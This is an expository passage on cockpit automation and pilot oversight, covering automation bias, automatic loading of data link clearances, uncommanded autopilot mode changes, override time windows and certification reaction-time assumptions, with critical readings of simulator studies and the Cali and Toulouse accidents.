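In the runway example, the evidence was hard to see. In another experiment, pilots had plenty of evidence and could study it without having to fly at the same time. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather with the help of a computer. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience.

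The computer displayed the weather and possible routes on a map and calculated fuel and arrival time for each route. The researchers built three versions and assigned ten pilots to each. With the first, pilots had to sketch their own routes, one waypoint at a time. With the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The third added a suggested route, which appeared as soon as the computer detected a problem. This version comes closest to management by consent, because pilots started with a finished proposal and could accept it or work out something else.

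All the pilots solved the same four cases in the same order. In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, and the researchers chose the weather so that the computer would suggest a poor route. It suggested a route to the east, between two severe storms that might merge, because its search treated the forecast as certain. A route to the west was safer, and the computer would find it if a pilot asked for a route that allowed light turbulence and light rain.

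One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who received the suggestion automatically. Layton and colleagues emphasise that a design could lead 40 percent of pilots to a poor plan, but the fair comparison is between four pilots and one, and they don't report a significance test for it. With groups of ten, a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten even if the design made no difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30).

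The first case is firmer evidence that a suggestion changes pilots' choices. The computer's route passed north of a storm, fairly close to it. Two versions could propose that route, and nine of ten pilots took it with each. Only two of the ten sketchers took it, and six stayed farther from the storm. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.004). Both routes were reasonable, so this case doesn't show that the suggestion led anyone into danger.

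Recordings of the pilots thinking aloud help explain the difference. The sketchers had to choose every leg of the route. When they reached the waypoint where the route could turn back towards the destination, they were looking at a close view of the storm, and some asked what would happen if it moved. Most of the other pilots judged a complete route on a map of the whole country and concluded that it looked fine. Layton and colleagues admit that they had made the same mistake. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not considered that the forecast might be wrong when they prepared this case.

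In the third case, nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction. Several of them generated the western route and rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then accepted the poor eastern route by default, without testing it as strictly. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for what happened. The pilots treated the suggestion as the plan to keep unless something better turned up.

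Pilots who sketched their own routes sometimes planned badly too. One sketcher produced the poor eastern route without any suggestion, by choosing each leg separately and never comparing the whole route with a western one. Another went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers hadn't opened the wind display. All ten pilots with the automatic suggestion took the faster northern route. A suggestion can therefore improve or worsen a pilot's decision, depending on whether the computer is right, and the pilot may not know whether it is.

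In a follow-up analysis, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) examined 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. They conclude that an early suggestion influences how people assess the situation as well as which plan they choose. This is a problem for management by consent because a pilot is supposed to compare the proposal with an independent assessment of the flight, and a proposal that arrives first can shape that assessment.

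### Following false advice

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied a broader tendency that they call automation bias. People may use an automated aid's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. This can lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows automated advice even though other evidence shows that it is wrong. A pilot who approves a route through a storm that is visible on the map commits an error of commission. Missing the deleted altitude limits is closer to an error of omission, because nothing drew attention to them.

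In one experiment, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid and half with the instruments alone. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those without it, presumably because they watched the aid instead of the instruments. Students with no professional training may follow an aid more readily than airline pilots do, so this experiment alone is weak evidence about how pilots behave.

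A separate study, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), tested professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most of the old dials. The pilots flew scenarios that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When they analysed the results afterwards, they found that pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Because the researchers did not create that feeling, it may not have caused the better performance. Conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more.

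When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" indications that they had expected but that had not been there. This finding by Mosier and colleagues is a reason to be cautious when a pilot reports having checked a proposal before approving it, because the pilot may sincerely be describing what the instruments would normally have shown.

Airlines try to catch such errors by having the second pilot confirm entries. This check is less independent than it seems, because both pilots tend to have the same understanding of the situation and of the automation. If neither knows that a runway change deletes the altitude limits, the second pilot is no more likely than the first to notice the deletion. Olson cites research by Mosier and Skitka in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors.

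### The accident near Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain while descending towards Cali, Colombia. The crash killed all but four of the 163 people on board, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The crew had approved a wrong action during a hurried descent in an automated aircraft, the conditions that Olson and Sarter later studied.

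The crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995 had planned to fly past the airport and land towards the north. They accepted an unexpected offer to land straight ahead, towards the south, and had to prepare a new approach while already descending. *B752, vicinity Cali Colombia, 1995*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the crew as unable to keep up with the aircraft. The flight management computer had removed a waypoint named Tulua from the stored route, and neither pilot realised this until they had passed Tulua.

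That deletion resembles the one in the runway example. When a crew entered a direct course to a waypoint, the FMC also removed all the waypoints in between from the displays. The Aviation Safety Network lists this logic among the factors that contributed to the accident.

The crew then made the fatal entry. They wanted to fly to Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway, which the approach chart identified by the letter R. In the FMC, however, R led to Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, roughly 100 miles away. One of the pilots selected the direct course and executed it, and the aircraft began turning east, away from Cali. The crew took almost a minute to realise that they were heading in nearly the opposite direction to the one they wanted, and they were still descending among mountains.

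The *Cali Accident Report*, the official report published by Colombia's Aeronautica Civil in 1996 and reproduced by the FAA, found that the pilot executed the entry without verifying it and without first getting the other pilot's approval, which violated the airline's procedures. The crew had also not been told that the R on the chart and the R in the computer referred to different beacons, so a pilot who reread the entry would have seen the letter that the chart appeared to require. To catch the error, the pilot had to check where the new course led.

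The aircraft did not turn until someone executed the entry, so the crew had a moment to object. The automation worked as designed, and the FMC required only one person to press the key. The airline required two people to agree, but the crew skipped this step under time pressure.

In the simulator experiments the automation proposed the wrong action, whereas at Cali a pilot entered Romeo. The approval step is supposed to catch that kind of error too, and this is arguably a harder test, since pilots who check their own entry already believe it is right. A single accident can't show how often pilots approve a wrong entry. Investigators looked closely at this one because the aircraft crashed, and nobody keeps a comparable record of wrong entries that crews caught before pressing EXEC.

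### From the simulator to airline flying

In a simulator, researchers can plant an error and know for certain whether the pilot caught it. The result is still only one part of the risk in airline flying, which depends on three rates:

risk per clearance = (how often an action is wrong) × (how often the crew misses it) × (how often nobody corrects it in time)

Suppose that one clearance in 1,000 led to a wrong proposal, that crews missed half of these, and that crews or controllers later corrected nine out of ten of the misses. One clearance in 20,000 would then lead to an uncorrected error. These numbers are invented, but they show why a miss rate of 50 percent in a simulator would not mean that half of all flights were in danger. Olson and Sarter's experiment provides evidence of how often crews miss wrong proposals, but not of how often wrong proposals occur, because every scenario was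 designed to include a conflict.

Planting so many conflicts may also have changed the pilots' behaviour. A pilot who has found a problem in each of the first three descents will probably look for one in the fourth, whereas an airline pilot may approve hundreds of sound clearances in a row. This would make pilots seem more vigilant in the simulator than they are at work. Other differences would have made them notice fewer conflicts. Researchers select conflicts that are difficult enough to be informative, and 757 pilots in the 1990s had little or no experience of loading clearances by data link. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

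Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to real flights than the miss rate is. If the same kind of pilot in the same simulator does worse under time pressure, pilots probably also do worse under time pressure on a real descent, even if the size of the effect differs. The comparison between kinds of conflict is somewhat weaker. Olson and Sarter used eight conflicts to represent several classes, so one unusually obscure conflict could have lowered the detection rate for its whole class.

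The flight-planning study is limited because its pilots chose a route at a desk and never had to fly it. A real crew could watch the storms on the aircraft's weather radar and change course again, and one pilot in the study chose a route expecting that he might have to modify it later. The fourth case also showed that pilots don't always agree on what counts as a wrong plan. Some took the shorter route around a storm, while others accepted three more minutes of flying to stay on the side the storm was moving away from. In such a case, a crew may reject a computer's suggestion because they prefer another route, without having caught an error.

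To measure pilots' judgement, researchers need to count wrongly refused proposals as well as wrongly approved ones. A pilot who refused every clearance would detect every conflict but would also delay every sound instruction from air traffic control.

These findings don't show that management by exception would be safer, because Olson and Sarter tested pilots only under management by consent. The same weak feedback would also make an automatic action hard to notice once it began.

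Airline incident reports can show that these errors happen outside the simulator, but they are a poor way to count them because crews can't report wrong approvals they never notice. Crews may report the ones they do notice, but they may misremember what the displays showed.

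## Does automatic loading of clearances make errors harder to notice?

When a clearance loads automatically, a pilot can approve it with a couple of keystrokes instead of typing it in. A pilot who types less may also think less about what the clearance says. Experimental results are mixed. They suggest that automatic loading makes it harder to notice errors that a pilot can catch only by knowing what the aircraft is doing at that moment. It may make other errors easier to notice, such as a route that leads to the wrong place.

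In all of these experiments, the pilot still had to approve the clearance. The researchers varied what the pilot did before approving it, such as typing the route or repeating it to the controller. They therefore compared different forms of management by consent, and their results can't show whether management by exception would be safer.

### Early results from six pilots

In *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft* (Chandra, 1989), six Boeing 757/767 pilots flew a simulator around Denver while a controller kept changing their route. The pilots received the changes by voice, text or graphics. With voice, the pilot wrote down the clearance, read it back to the controller and typed it into the FMC. With text, the clearance appeared on the FMC's screen, and the pilot accepted it with a key and then typed it in. With graphics, the same text appeared,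 but the new route also loaded automatically and appeared as a dashed line on the map.

The pilots received 60 unacceptable clearances, about a third of the total. Some led through a thunderstorm, for example, and others sent the aircraft to Colorado Springs instead of Denver.

| How the clearance arrived | Noticed before accepting | Noticed later | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, typed in by the pilot | 4 | 14 | 1 |
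| Text, typed in by the pilot | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Text and map, loaded automatically | 7 | 10 | 4 |

The pilots missed 5 percent of the bad clearances with voice (1 of 19) and 19 percent with automatic loading (4 of 21). Chandra concluded that their awareness was comparable in all three conditions. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, saw a possible loss of awareness in the same numbers but acknowledged that there were too few trials to confirm it. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in three even if the method made no difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.35). The evidence is weaker still because all the data came from only six pilots, which the test does not take into account.

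The comparison also can't isolate the effect of automatic loading, because the graphic condition added a map and removed both the typing and the spoken readback. If the map helped pilots see errors, it could have hidden some harm caused by the loading.

When pilots noticed the errors is more interesting than how many they missed. With voice, they caught most of the bad clearances only after accepting them. Chandra observed that pilots who had to type often entered the most urgent part first, to get the autopilot heading the right way, and then entered the rest with less time pressure. These pilots have to return to the clearance after accepting it, while pilots whose whole route is already loaded do not. That may be why pilots with automatic loading caught more errors at the start and fewer afterwards, though these differences are small too.

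The pilots finished acceptable route changes much faster with automatic loading and rated their workload as lower, and both differences were statistically significant. But they didn't all use the saved time for checking. Some always compared a loaded route with their paper charts before accepting it, some did so afterwards, and some never looked at the charts.

### Separating the loading from the display

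Hahn and Hansman varied the loading and the display separately. They recruited nine 757/767 pilots from one airline, who had flown an average of about 13,300 hours. Each pilot flew ten simulated descents of about 20 minutes towards airports between Washington and Boston, with a researcher acting as the second pilot.

The ten descents covered different combinations of display and procedure:

- **Automatic loading:** six descents, with voice, text and graphics, each with and without a readback.
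- **Manual entry with a readback:** three descents, one each with voice, text and graphics.
- **Manual entry without a readback:** one descent, with voice only.

During each descent, the pilot received five clearances, two of which were unacceptable. One led into a storm and the other contained a routing error. In one kind of routing error, the controller cleared the aircraft to land on one runway but sent it to a waypoint for another. At Baltimore, the clearance was for runway 33 Left, but the waypoint was BALTO, which belongs to the approach to runway 28. In another kind, the clearance named a runway that the destination didn't have. For example, the controller told pilots bound for Washington National to expect runway 13, which is at Harrisburg, Pennsylvania.

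A third kind of routing error, used in 28 clearances, sent the aircraft in an illogical direction. Hahn and Hansman left these clearances out of their analysis of routing errors because real controllers often use odd detours to space out traffic. One pilot said that crews flying into New York "expect anything".

The pilots noticed 96 percent of the 83 clearances into storms but only 55 percent of the 52 remaining routing errors. They caught nearly all the storm clearances whichever procedure they used, so we can't learn much about loading from those cases. The routing errors left more room for a difference between the procedures. Pilots noticed 64 percent of them with automatic loading and 42 percent with manual entry.

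Hahn and Hansman started from the idea that awareness depends on how many times a pilot goes over a clearance. A pilot who receives a clearance, reads it back and types it in goes over it three times, while one who receives it and lets it load automatically goes over it once. On that view, the pilots who typed should have caught more errors. During the experiment, the researchers came to think that the kind of review mattered more than the number of reviews.

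Typing makes a pilot pay attention to each name and number, but not necessarily to where the route goes. A pilot can type the waypoint BALTO correctly without realising that it leads to a different runway. To catch that error, the pilot has to compare the waypoint with the approach chart, and typing takes time that the pilot could spend on this comparison. Hahn and Hansman found that pilots took much longer to carry out clearances with manual entry. Some of their pilots also said that automatic loading would give them more time to evaluate a new clearance.

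### How much weight the result can bear

Hahn and Hansman had too little data to confirm the advantage of automatic loading statistically. Their percentages are consistent with roughly 20 of 31 errors noticed with automatic loading and 9 of 21 with manual entry. With those counts, a gap at least as large would appear by chance about one time in six (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.16).

The equipment probably also exaggerated the advantage. Pilots typed on an ordinary IBM keyboard, which is laid out differently from the FMC keypad in their aircraft. This may have made manual entry slower and more distracting than it would have been in flight. Hahn and Hansman mention this, and add that pilots who volunteer for such an experiment may be keener on new technology than most.

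The timing of the clearances may have had a similar effect. To keep each descent moving, the controller sent the next clearance after a set interval, and an error the pilot hadn't noticed by then counted as missed. Hahn and Hansman thought this might lower detection equally in every condition. But if typing took up more of the interval, the cut-off would have lowered detection more for pilots who typed than for the others.

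The design was also somewhat unbalanced. Half of the manual descents used voice, compared with a third of the automatic ones, and pilots noticed significantly fewer routing errors with voice than with graphics. Some of the gap between 64 and 42 percent may therefore come from how the clearance arrived rather than from whether it was loaded manually or automatically.

These weaknesses make the experiment poor evidence that automatic loading helps, but it is better evidence against the assumption that typing protects pilots from bad routes. Pilots who typed in every waypoint themselves still missed more than half of the routing errors.

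### Text and maps

The choice of display made a clearer difference than automatic loading did. In Hahn and Hansman's graphic condition, the new route flashed green and orange on the map, next to the weather radar image, without any text. In this condition, pilots immediately rejected every clearance into a storm, compared with 52 percent when clearances came as text and 56 percent when they came by voice. The difference was statistically significant and is easy to explain, since a pilot can see at a glance that a line crosses a storm.

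For storms, the map mainly saved time, since pilots eventually caught all but three of the 83 storm clearances, whether they arrived by graphics, text or voice. Across all errors, pilots noticed 91 percent with graphics, 78 percent with text and 76 percent with voice, but the sample was too small to confirm that graphics were better.

The drawback of graphics was that new altitudes and speeds appeared on separate instruments, so the pilot had to look in several places to put the clearance together. Some pilots said that a changed runway or an altitude limit at a waypoint was hard to make out. Text was better for such details because it put the whole clearance in one place. Eight of the nine pilots wanted both text and graphics, and Hahn and Hansman recommended further work on a combined display.

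Even on a combined display, a wrong altitude can be harder to notice than a wrong turn if the altitude appears only as a number, because the error can leave the shape of the route on the map unchanged.

### A "descent" to a higher altitude

The main evidence against automatic loading comes from a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes. Some pilots in the study used a system that loaded data link clearances into both the FMC and the mode control panel. They were less likely to notice the error in a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their own.

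If pilots missed the error, the aircraft began to climb. Those who had used automatic loading knew less about their current altitude, so they were slower to step in and sometimes tried the wrong remedy. Some thought the autopilot was faulty and began troubleshooting it, although it was following the clearance they had accepted.

In this case, manual entry may have provided a useful clue that automatic loading removes. During a descent, the altitude set on the mode control panel is normally at or below the aircraft's own. To enter a higher altitude, a pilot has to turn the knob up while following an instruction to descend. A pilot who notices this has good reason to reread the message.

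Automatic loading also continued to cause harm after the approval. A pilot who knows the aircraft was level at 11,000 feet can make sense of a climb towards 12,000 and stop it, but one who has lost track of the altitude has to work out where the aircraft was, where it is going and why while it is climbing. In terms of the three rates in the previous section, loading made crews more likely to miss the error and less likely to correct it in time.

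Olson reports the direction of these differences but gives no rates, so the effect could be large or small. The result also covers only one unusual kind of error, in which a controller tells a crew to descend to a higher altitude. Controllers rarely have a reason to do this, although they might by mistake if they misread the aircraft's position or mixed up two flights.

### Can both findings be right?

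Olson suggests that automation can improve strategic awareness while weakening tactical awareness. Strategic awareness is knowledge of the general route and its relation to waypoints and hazards. Tactical awareness is knowledge of the details of controlling the aircraft, such as its present altitude. A pilot who doesn't have to type in a clearance may have more attention to give the route, but may also become less aware of details they would have noticed while typing.

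This fits both results. A pilot needs a picture of the whole approach to realise that BALTO belongs to another runway, and needs to know the present altitude to realise that 12,000 feet isn't a descent.

However, neither experiment properly tests the explanation. Researchers would have to show, with the same kind of pilots and equipment, that loading helps pilots notice one kind of error and hinders them from noticing the other. Hahn and Hansman planted no errors like the false descent, so they could not have detected a loss of tactical awareness. The gain they found in strategic awareness might be due to chance or to the unfamiliar keyboard. Chandra's bad clearances were more varied, but there were too few of each type to compare.

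Another possibility is that the effect depends on what gets loaded. Hahn and Hansman's system loaded new routes, while the one Olson describes also set the mode control panel. Loading a route might do little to hide errors because the pilot can still see the route on the map, while loading an altitude might hide more of them because the pilot no longer has any reason to look at the number.

Olson also cites research on pilots watching for failures during automatic landing approaches. Automation improved their performance as long as it reduced their workload without taking away feedback about the system. If the same is true of clearances, the problem with automatic loading is the lost feedback, not the reduced effort. Pilots learned something about the state of their aircraft by typing, and no display replaced that information. A designer could then keep automatic loading and show the cleared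 altitude next to the current one, with an arrow pointing up or down.

A better display will make up for the loss of typing if pilots mainly need the information, but not if typing keeps them alert simply because it is work. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by planting both route and altitude errors and independently varying how clearances are loaded and how altitude is displayed.

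### Reading the clearance back

A pilot who receives a clearance by voice repeats it to the controller, who can catch mishearings by comparing the repetition with the original instruction. This is much less useful when the clearance was wrong from the start, because an accurate repetition sounds correct to the controller who gave it.

A readback could still help if saying the clearance aloud makes the pilot think about it. In Hahn and Hansman's experiment, requiring a readback seemed to help pilots notice more routing errors when clearances loaded automatically, but fewer when pilots entered them manually. Neither trend was statistically reliable, and the manual-entry comparison is especially weak because in it pilots flew without a readback only when clearances came by voice.

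Hahn and Hansman think that a readback might prompt the pilot to look more closely at a clearance they would otherwise accept too easily. This would explain why readbacks helped only with automatic loading. A pilot who is about to type the clearance has to go through it again anyway, and a readback may just add another task.

Most pilots ranked and rated automatic loading without a readback highest, but their ratings varied widely (a standard deviation of 2.85 on a ten-point scale). Ratings for automatic loading with a readback were consistently high (a standard deviation of 0.85), and every pilot ranked this procedure first or second. Hahn and Hansman recommended keeping the readback, but pointed out that one pilot could read the clearance aloud to the other instead of to the controller. This would keep the benefit of speaking without occupying the radio.

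### Automatic loading in an airliner simulator

Hahn and Hansman tested one pilot at a time on a simplified simulator. Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues (2013), in *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area*, used a full Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA, with the data link equipment the aircraft carries in service. Ten two-pilot crews each flew six descents towards San Francisco. They could load some of the clearances automatically in three of the descents, and had to enter the same clearances by hand in the other three.

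The crews took an average of 34 seconds to answer a data link message, compared with 4 seconds for a spoken one. They also took longer over messages that could load automatically than over messages that could not, which surprised the researchers because loading saves typing.

Martin and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Crews may have examined these messages more carefully because they were about to rely on the automation, or they may have needed time to work out what would load, since the system could often take in only part of a clearance. The first explanation is reassuring, but the second suggests a new kind of mistake. A crew may believe the computer has the whole clearance when it has only the route, and so forget to set the altitude. All the loadable messages also contained route information, so they may simply have taken longer to read.

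Response times can't show which explanation is right. Martin and colleagues counted communication errors, such as a pilot saying 250 knots when the clearance was for 260, but didn't measure how often crews caught a bad clearance. Communication errors occurred in 57 of the 920 messages and were more common with voice than with data link.

Most of the errors between crew and controller occurred with spoken clearances, probably because the pilots often made mistakes while reading the clearance back. Data link removes this readback, which is both a check and a source of mistakes. Data link made little difference to how often the two pilots misunderstood each other.

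Some clearances confused crews whether they arrived by voice or by data link. Crews made more errors and asked more questions when an instruction took effect later, as in "At BOLDR, reduce speed to 250". They also had more trouble with messages that contained several instructions. With a written message, pilots don't have to remember the words, but they still have to work out how a later instruction fits with what the aircraft is doing now. Automatic loading saves the most typing on long clearances of this kind, which also give the pilot the most to check.

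### Typing errors against missed errors

Automatic loading may reduce pilots' errors, but crews may also be less likely to notice wrong elements in a clearance when they load it than when they enter it by hand. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier thesis, Logsdon (1996), for these seemingly conflicting findings in *An examination of data link autoload and message length*.

Both can be true because the errors come from different places. Automatic loading prevents a pilot from typing 21,000 instead of 12,000. It doesn't prevent a controller from sending the wrong altitude, and it copies that altitude into the aircraft's computers exactly. Whether loading makes flying safer overall depends on how common each kind of error is:

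change in uncaught errors = (wrong clearances × rise in miss rate) − (typing errors × share that crews miss)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 10,000 clearances arrive wrong, and that loading raises the share of these that crews miss from 40 to 60 percent. Crews would then miss two more wrong clearances. Suppose also that crews make 40 typing errors when entering the same 10,000 clearances by hand, and fail to catch four of them. Loading would prevent those four, so there would be two fewer uncaught errors overall. But if 30 clearances arrived wrong instead of 10, loading would cause crews to miss six more, and there would be two more uncaught errors overall. The calculation treats every error as equally dangerous, although a wrong altitude near high ground is far more dangerous than a wrong speed in cruise.

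Chandra reports that pilots estimated 5 to 10 percent of the route changes they received in real flying were unacceptable. If that many clearances were wrong in ways that crews could easily miss, even a small rise in the miss rate would outweigh the typing errors that loading prevents. But the estimate covers only bad clearances that pilots noticed. It probably includes many that they refused without difficulty, such as a turn into a visible storm, and it dates from a time when clearances came by voice.

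All the pilots in the 747 study favoured automatic loading, and most believed that it reduced data entry errors. Captains also rated their workload as significantly higher when they entered clearances by hand, though not on every route. But pilots can judge how much work loading saves them better than they can judge how many wrong clearances it leads them to accept without noticing.

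## Can pilots notice and stop an automatic action in time?

Under management by consent, a pilot who misses an error in a loaded clearance has still had a chance to refuse it. Under management by exception, the aircraft may already be turning, climbing or slowing down when the pilot first has to respond. To prevent harm by overriding the automation, the pilot must notice an action that nobody in the cockpit asked for, work out its cause, choose a remedy and carry it out in time.

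### Mode changes that no pilot commands

Pilots select many autopilot modes themselves. The autopilot also changes mode without a command when the aircraft reaches a target, or when staying in the current mode would take the aircraft outside its safe limits (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*).

When an aircraft reaches its target altitude, it levels off and the autopilot routinely changes from a climb mode to altitude hold. If the controller then clears the crew to a higher altitude, the pilots must set the new altitude and select a climb mode again. A crew that hasn't noticed the change to altitude hold may set only the altitude and wait for a climb that doesn't start.

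Changes that protect the aircraft are harder to follow. On the Boeing 737-300, the most common one works like this, with invented numbers:

1. A pilot selects vertical speed mode and sets a climb of 3,000 feet per minute.
2. The autopilot raises the nose to hold that rate, while the engines supply the thrust to hold the airspeed.
3. The engines produce less thrust as the air gets thinner, and the airspeed begins to fall.
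4. Before the aircraft gets too slow, the autopilot changes to level change mode and lowers the nose to recover the airspeed.
5. The aircraft keeps climbing, but only at the rate the engines can sustain, perhaps 1,200 feet per minute.

The change prevents a stall, so few pilots would object if they knew about it. But a crew that has promised a controller to reach a certain altitude by a certain waypoint may now break that promise without realising it.

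The aircraft shows the active modes as short labels, usually along the top of the primary flight display. In the example, one abbreviation replaces another. On many Boeing airliners a box surrounds a new label for about ten seconds, and most routine changes make no sound. A pilot can also infer the change from the aircraft's behaviour, but only after the climb rate has begun to drop.

### How often the automation surprises pilots

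Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. The respondents were experienced, with an average of 944 hours on the 737-300. Earlier experience with glass cockpits seemed to help, since 72 percent of the pilots new to them reported surprises, compared with 42 percent of those who had flown one before, but the second group had only 19 pilots.

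The percentages probably overstate the problem. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those who remembered a bad surprise had more reason to reply. Also, a pilot who agreed with the statement might have been surprised once a week or once a year.

The pilots' written descriptions are more useful than the ratings. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot hadn't commanded, most often from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 concerned how the FMC calculated and flew descents. In one of these, a crew planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't change the cruise altitude in the FMC. The aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have begun descending, and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew found the cause. Once they started the descent, the FMC flew it at 6,000 feet per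 minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

Six reports described trouble with the override itself. In one, a controller asked a crew on final approach to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees to make room for other traffic. The crew knew what the aircraft was doing and tried the two obvious controls, altitude hold and heading select, but the autopilot stayed in approach mode. They eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems.

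Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 in a simulator. They observed 15 training sessions of about three hours each, in which an instructor could stop the flight and ask the pilots to explain what the automation was doing. The pilots learned the standard tasks quickly, but in the last three sessions they still had difficulty keeping track of uncommanded mode changes. Some could describe how the automatic thrust worked during a normal take-off and climb but couldn't apply that knowledge to an aborted take-off.

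Neither study measured how often pilots missed a mode change. The survey relied on pilots' memories and covered only changes they eventually noticed, while the training sessions included pilots who were still learning. But both methods found the same kinds of difficulty, so it is less likely that a few unhappy respondents invented the problem or that training alone would fix it.

### Why pilots overlook a label in front of them

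Researchers can track a pilot's eyes to see whether the pilot looked at a mode label. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues in which twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The scenario included several events designed to test their understanding of the automation. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions and also examined what they understood about the system.

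The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as airspeed and altitude, far more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check the mode label after selecting a mode themselves, or to notice when the autopilot changed mode on its own. Some looked at a new label without working out what it meant for the flight. The researchers attributed these failures partly to the displays and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the more complex modes.

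Pilots tend to look at the mode labels when they have a reason to expect a change, such as just after pressing a button. This is reasonable most of the time, because airspeed and altitude matter in every phase of flight and can change at any moment, while a mode label may stay the same for an hour. But when a mode changes without a pilot's command, the pilot has no such reason to look at the label.

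If a pilot who expects no change glanced at the mode labels once a minute, and the box around a new label lasted ten seconds, the pilot would see the box after only about one change in six. The new label stays on the display after the box has gone, but the pilot has to remember what was there before to recognise it as new.

Eye movements are an imperfect measure of awareness. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot can look straight at an indication without understanding it, and can also know something without having looked at its indication. For instance, a pilot may sense a change of thrust from the sound of the engines.

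An airliner also has a second pilot, whose job includes monitoring. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) reports that most research has followed individual pilots while they were flying, and very little has examined the monitoring pilot or the two together. The second pilot should improve the odds of noticing a change. If each pilot independently missed half of all changes, the crew would miss a quarter. But two pilots who share the same expectations are likely to look away from the labels at the same times, so the crew would probably miss more than that.

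### How long the pilot has

Noticing the change is only the first use of the override window, which opens with the first sign of the automatic action. The pilot succeeds only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < override window

Pilots have more time to stop a slow deviation than a fast one. If an airliner is cruising at 420 knots, or seven nautical miles a minute, and the autopilot turns it ten degrees away from its intended route, it drifts about 1.2 miles sideways every minute. If a drift of four miles would take it too close to other traffic, it reaches that point in about 200 seconds. If the aircraft needs 20 seconds to turn back, the override window is about 180 seconds.

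Suppose the autopilot raises the nose by three degrees per second after take-off, and the pilot must start to correct this before the nose has risen by 18 degrees. The override window is then six seconds. The times in the table are invented for illustration.

| Step | Slow route deviation | Fast pitch-up | Fast pitch-up, pilot disconnects at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
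| Diagnose | 40 s | 3 s | 0 s |
| Decide | 15 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Act | 10 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 155 s | 6.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Override window | 180 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| In time? | Yes, by 25 s | No, by 0.5 s | Yes, by 2.5 s |

In the slow case, noticing the turn takes most of the time. The turn is gentle, nothing feels wrong, and a pilot who looks at the map half a minute later than in the table runs out of time. In the fast case, the pilot feels the nose rise almost at once but has no time to find out why. The crew can still succeed by disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand before they understand the cause. This works only if disconnecting stops the harmful action and a pilot can fly the aircraft in the state it is in.

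A designer needs to know how long the slower pilots take to notice an automatic action, even if the average falls within the time available. If pilots take 90 seconds on average to notice the slow turn, some will take 30 seconds and others three minutes, and the second group will notice too late to stop it.

In 1994, an Airbus A330 pitched up rapidly and crashed at Toulouse during a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Rudisill recounts that the autopilot changed, without a command, to a mode with no pitch limit and raised the nose to 32 degrees. The aircraft lost airspeed and stalled before the crew could disengage the automation and take control. Airbus later added a pitch limit to that mode, which made the crew's safety depend less on how fast they reacted.

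### The response times assumed in certification

Regulators have to assume some response time from the pilot when they approve an autopilot. Under the American rule in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), an autopilot must not create dangerous deviations even when it malfunctions, assuming the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time".

FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which advises manufacturers on how to comply, says that a pilot should normally need at least one second to recognise a failure that suddenly drives a control to its limit. A test pilot must then wait before starting to recover, to represent an airline pilot's reaction time. The wait is three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, and one second during manoeuvres and on approach. In the last part of a landing, for example below 80 feet, the test pilot may react without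 delay. The shortest time from failure to the start of recovery is therefore four seconds in cruise and two seconds on approach.

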